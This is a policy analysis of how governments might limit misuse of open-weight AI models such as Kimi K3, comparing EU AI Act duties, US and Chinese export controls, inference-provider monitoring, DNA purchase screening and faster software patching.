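The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, including preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public, though protecting them against theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

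A common estimate of the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Several Chinese developers were already training on roughly that much text in 2025. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion tokens, so most models that fit on a home computer stay below the threshold, even though they may be good enough for fraud.

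A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it reflects the fact that an open model is barely possible to monitor after release, and focuses instead on earlier safeguards, good documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines. The Act also covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, but a company with no European business has little to lose. It could exclude Europe from its licence, which would deter law-abiding European firms but not gangs.

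### Washington's argument over Chinese models

In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government to keep the option open and collect better evidence. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, excluded weights that developers had published. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

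Trump's officials then considered several measures against Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. One was to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Another would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. They also considered supply-chain rules and an official warning from security agencies. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked all of these measures.

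Kimi K3's arrival in July 2026 revived these ideas. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising *New York Times* reporting, says officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

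Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the government to leave open-weight models alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that America's lead in AI depends on spreading the technology through every sector, and that open weights help to do this. The signers also had business reasons. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, observes that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, and that companies such as the coding platform Replit can build products on cheap models made by others. OpenAI's position is less clear, because The Decoder reports that it had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals before it signed the letter.

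Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He preferred to restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

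Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was a pandemic virus, which a capable model might help someone produce quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

His point about legitimate businesses applies to most of the proposals Washington was considering. They would have protected American customers from security flaws in Chinese models, or punished Chinese companies for copying American ones. Those may be good aims, but the proposals would have had little effect on an extortion gang that already runs Kimi K3 on a rented server abroad.

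President Trump signed an order on June 3 calling for a system of tests before release, but his administration then backed off. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the resulting framework, which appeared in August, is voluntary, covers closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told AI companies on August 4 that they might add open models later. The government kept the text private, and in October *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

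Some critics of a ban think the framework leaves out too much. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants Chinese models to face the same mandatory safety tests as any others. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers must still reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This seems the better position on small groups, because the danger depends on what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, whatever country it comes from.

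At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law on the most capable models. According to a summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), government agencies or outside testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Amodei would hold back models that reach a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. In July, he wanted testing to cover open and closed models alike. If this rule did the same, open models would be less likely to pass, because few safeguards still work after a model's weights are published, but the rule would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

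Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, calling them important to America's freedom to innovate and saying that they help researchers improve safety (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. A law that required a licence to publish weights could be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

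### What export controls can reach

Export controls work best on something the exporter still holds. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. No government could shut down Kimi K3 this way, because no central service controls access to it.

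American export rules have long exempted most technology and software that is already public. Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are unpublished weights, access to hosted models, advanced chips, and trade with particular developers. These controls mostly affect the next model, since anyone who has downloaded the current one can keep using it.

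Chip controls are probably the strongest of these measures. A Chinese developer with fewer chips would take longer to match a new closed model, which would give defenders more time to prepare. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already weakened these controls. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on access to models at the point where people run them.

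Blacklisting a developer has achieved less. The United States put Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025. The company has since published GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the former State Department official writes that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built its models into their products. The list restricts what American companies can sell to Zhipu but doesn't stop them from using the models it releases for free.

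The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology that it considers a security risk. It used this power in 2024 to ban antivirus products from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in 2025 to exclude Chinese technology from internet-connected cars. It could use the same power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. A company such as Microsoft would comply, and some gangs would lose a convenient supplier.

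Even after a ban, a small group could easily find a copy of an open-weight model, because the files are so easy to move. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so it fits on one portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. A 30-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes. If the United States banned Kimi K3, copies would remain in China, Europe and everywhere else that people had downloaded it, and anyone there could send one back. A ban would work much better on companies, which have offices and auditors, than on a cell that keeps its copy on a hard drive.

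Controls on America's own open models would also require developers to check each user's identity. According to another article in Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. A third Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models. A gang would lose little from such a shutdown, because the strongest open models are already Chinese.

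### China's draft rules

China is the country best placed to delay the next dangerous release. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

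The exemption means that the draft would do nothing about the Chinese models that small groups can already download. Its effect on future models is less certain, because simplified licensing could still let officials review a new model before its developer publishes it. They could then stop a release that would help terrorists, or keep a commercially valuable model in China. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim and said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

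### Companies that run or host the models

Inference providers are best placed to catch a small group that wants to use a large model, because the group probably can't afford its own machines. A provider could watch for abuse, close accounts, and put a filter in front of a model whose own refusals are weak. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that miss their aims, also recommends that policymakers pay more attention to firms that provide access to models.

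These firms currently promise very little. The former State Department official found only one major provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess the risk. The article proposes government testing standards for cloud companies and coding platforms. The US standards agency can't make such guidelines binding, but the government can write them into federal contracts, as it did when it made the agency's guidance on protecting sensitive information a condition of defence contracts.

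Small groups would be affected mainly by providers monitoring how customers use a model, rather than by testing the model for flaws. A useful rule would require providers to identify customers who use the most capable models heavily, keep records for a limited time and warn other providers about serious abuse. Warnings matter because a group whose account is blocked can move to another service, as Boko Haram's units did. Providers would have to share enough information to recognise the same customer without sharing everyone's private conversations.

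Developers could impose similar duties through their licences. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could make monitoring a condition of that agreement.

Governments could impose a monitoring duty and still let American companies host Chinese models, but a ban on hosting might undermine that duty. Police can send a legal request to a provider in Virginia and usually get an answer. If a ban drives that provider's customers to one in a country that doesn't cooperate, investigators lose access to their records.

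The main drawback of letting providers read requests is the loss of privacy. A clinic or law firm that doesn't want its requests read can run a smaller model on its own machines, but so can a fraudster.

Sites that host model files can see who downloads a model but not what they do with it. These sites can remove models advertised for crime, as Hugging Face did with one marketed for cyberattacks, and make stripped models harder to find. Requiring them to remove every stripped model would inconvenience novelists and safety researchers, and a determined group would find copies elsewhere. The requirement would probably have more effect on impulsive lone attackers and teenagers who want to make fake nudes, since many of them will look only in the easiest place.

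### Criminal law and dangerous purchases

Most of this harm is already illegal, whatever tool the offender uses. Criminal law can still fill gaps where AI creates a new kind of harm. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, whether the model was open or closed. It also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request.

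A law against possessing a model stripped of its safeguards would be much harder to justify. These models are popular, and most people who download them probably have harmless reasons. Police would have a large new group of offenders and no easy way to tell which ones were dangerous. A narrower approach is to punish people who sell access to a model as a tool for crime. Sellers have to advertise and take payments, so police have something to investigate.

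The threat of prison works better on some small groups than on others. Members of a ransomware gang want to stay free and spend their money, but a longer sentence won't deter an attacker who expects to die. The police have to act before that kind of attack, when purchases are one of the few things they can see.

A group that learns from a model how to make a weapon still has to buy the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Most of the industry already does this voluntarily, according to clickyquack, a writer on the forum LessWrong, but a group needs only one supplier that doesn't. The writer thinks a US Senate bill introduced in January 2026, S.3741, would solve much of the problem nationally, but it has stalled because no crisis has made it feel urgent.

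Screening works against attackers using any AI model, or none, and delays only the small number of scientists who order something worrying. It also applies to conventional weapons. EU law restricts the sale to the public of some ingredients for explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Özcan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of laboratory equipment and dangerous chemicals, and better protection for sensitive biological databases. None of these measures would affect fraudsters, who don't need to buy anything suspicious.

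### Is anyone using the preparation time?

Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched the closed model Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. Counting from the release of Mythos 5, defenders had at most five months to prepare for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Developers and defenders used some of the available time well. Defenders with early access to the previous model, Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws, and OpenAI now gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. According to The Decoder, an alliance Nvidia launched for open security tools has grown from a handful of members to more than 230. But finding a flaw protects users only once the software maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix, and neither the number of flaws found nor the number of alliance members measures that.

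The government's June order wasted some of the time in which defenders had the better tools, whatever it did for national security. It led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everybody, including any hospital or software company using them for defence, while Chinese developers could keep working.

The attacks of 2026 also suggest that many organisations aren't ready for the models criminals already have. Many of the known break-ins relied on weak or leaked passwords and old flaws. The organisations affected needed better passwords, a second check at login and updates that were already available, rather than Mythos. These cases include only organisations whose defences failed, so we can learn little from them about the ones that used their time well.

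A simple model shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Suppose organisations install an update at a steady rate, so that half of those still exposed do so in each period of h months. After t months, the share still exposed is

exposed share = 0.5^(t/h)

With four months of preparation time, the results are:

| Time for half to install the update | Still exposed after 4 months | After 5 months |
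|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 3% |
| 2 months | 25% | 18% |
| 3 months | 40% | 31% |
| 6 months | 63% | 56% |

Cutting the installation time from three months to two reduces the exposed share from 40% to 25%. The developer would have to hold the model back another two months to get the same result. These installation times are invented, and some old equipment never gets an update. But a government outside China can't order Moonshot to delay a release, while it can pay for its own hospitals to install updates faster.

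Early access for defenders should therefore go first to the makers of widely used software. Hospitals and small towns mostly need staff to install security patches as soon as they come out, and money to replace equipment that manufacturers no longer support.

Özcan and colleagues recommend national teams that track attacks involving AI, shared systems for reporting incidents, and regular exercises that cover biological as well as computer attacks. In biology, four or five months is enough time to write a response plan or start screening orders, but far too little to develop and stockpile a new treatment.

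### What each option costs and who has to agree

The table compares the main options. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these costs.

| Option | Whom it binds | Cost to lawful users | Needs US–China cooperation? | How a small group could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests and tiered release | Developers | Low for most models, high for the strongest | Yes | Use models that are already public |
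| Ban on hosting Chinese models | American companies | High | No, but copies remain abroad | Use a foreign host |
| Chip controls | Chip makers and cloud companies | Low outside China | No | Wait longer for a better model |
| Monitoring by inference providers | Providers | Some loss of privacy | Partly | Run a smaller model or find a criminal host |
| Removal of stripped models | Hosting sites | Moderate for researchers and writers | Partly | Find another copy |
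| Screening of purchases | Sellers | Low | Partly, for foreign suppliers | Look for a seller that doesn't check |
| Faster repairs | Software makers and users | Money and some disruption | No | Choose another target |

Purchase screening and faster repairs are the easiest measures to justify, since they burden lawful users little and would be worth having even if open models stopped improving. But neither covers every harm, because screening does nothing about fraud or fake images and repairs do nothing about a bombing. Monitoring by inference providers covers more kinds of harm but misses people who run a model themselves. A hosting ban has the worst balance of benefits and burdens of the seven measures, because most of the burden falls on lawful businesses.

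Only action before release could keep a newly dangerous ability out of every small group's hands, and for the most capable open models that requires China's cooperation. A general agreement on open weights seems unlikely because they have been such a commercial success for Chinese companies, but a narrower one might be possible. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to include China, and he thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is realistic because it is in China's interest too. In his November essay, he welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September. Next, each country could test its own developers' strongest models for help with biological weapons before publication and share the results. Neither would have to reveal how the models work or stop publishing other models.
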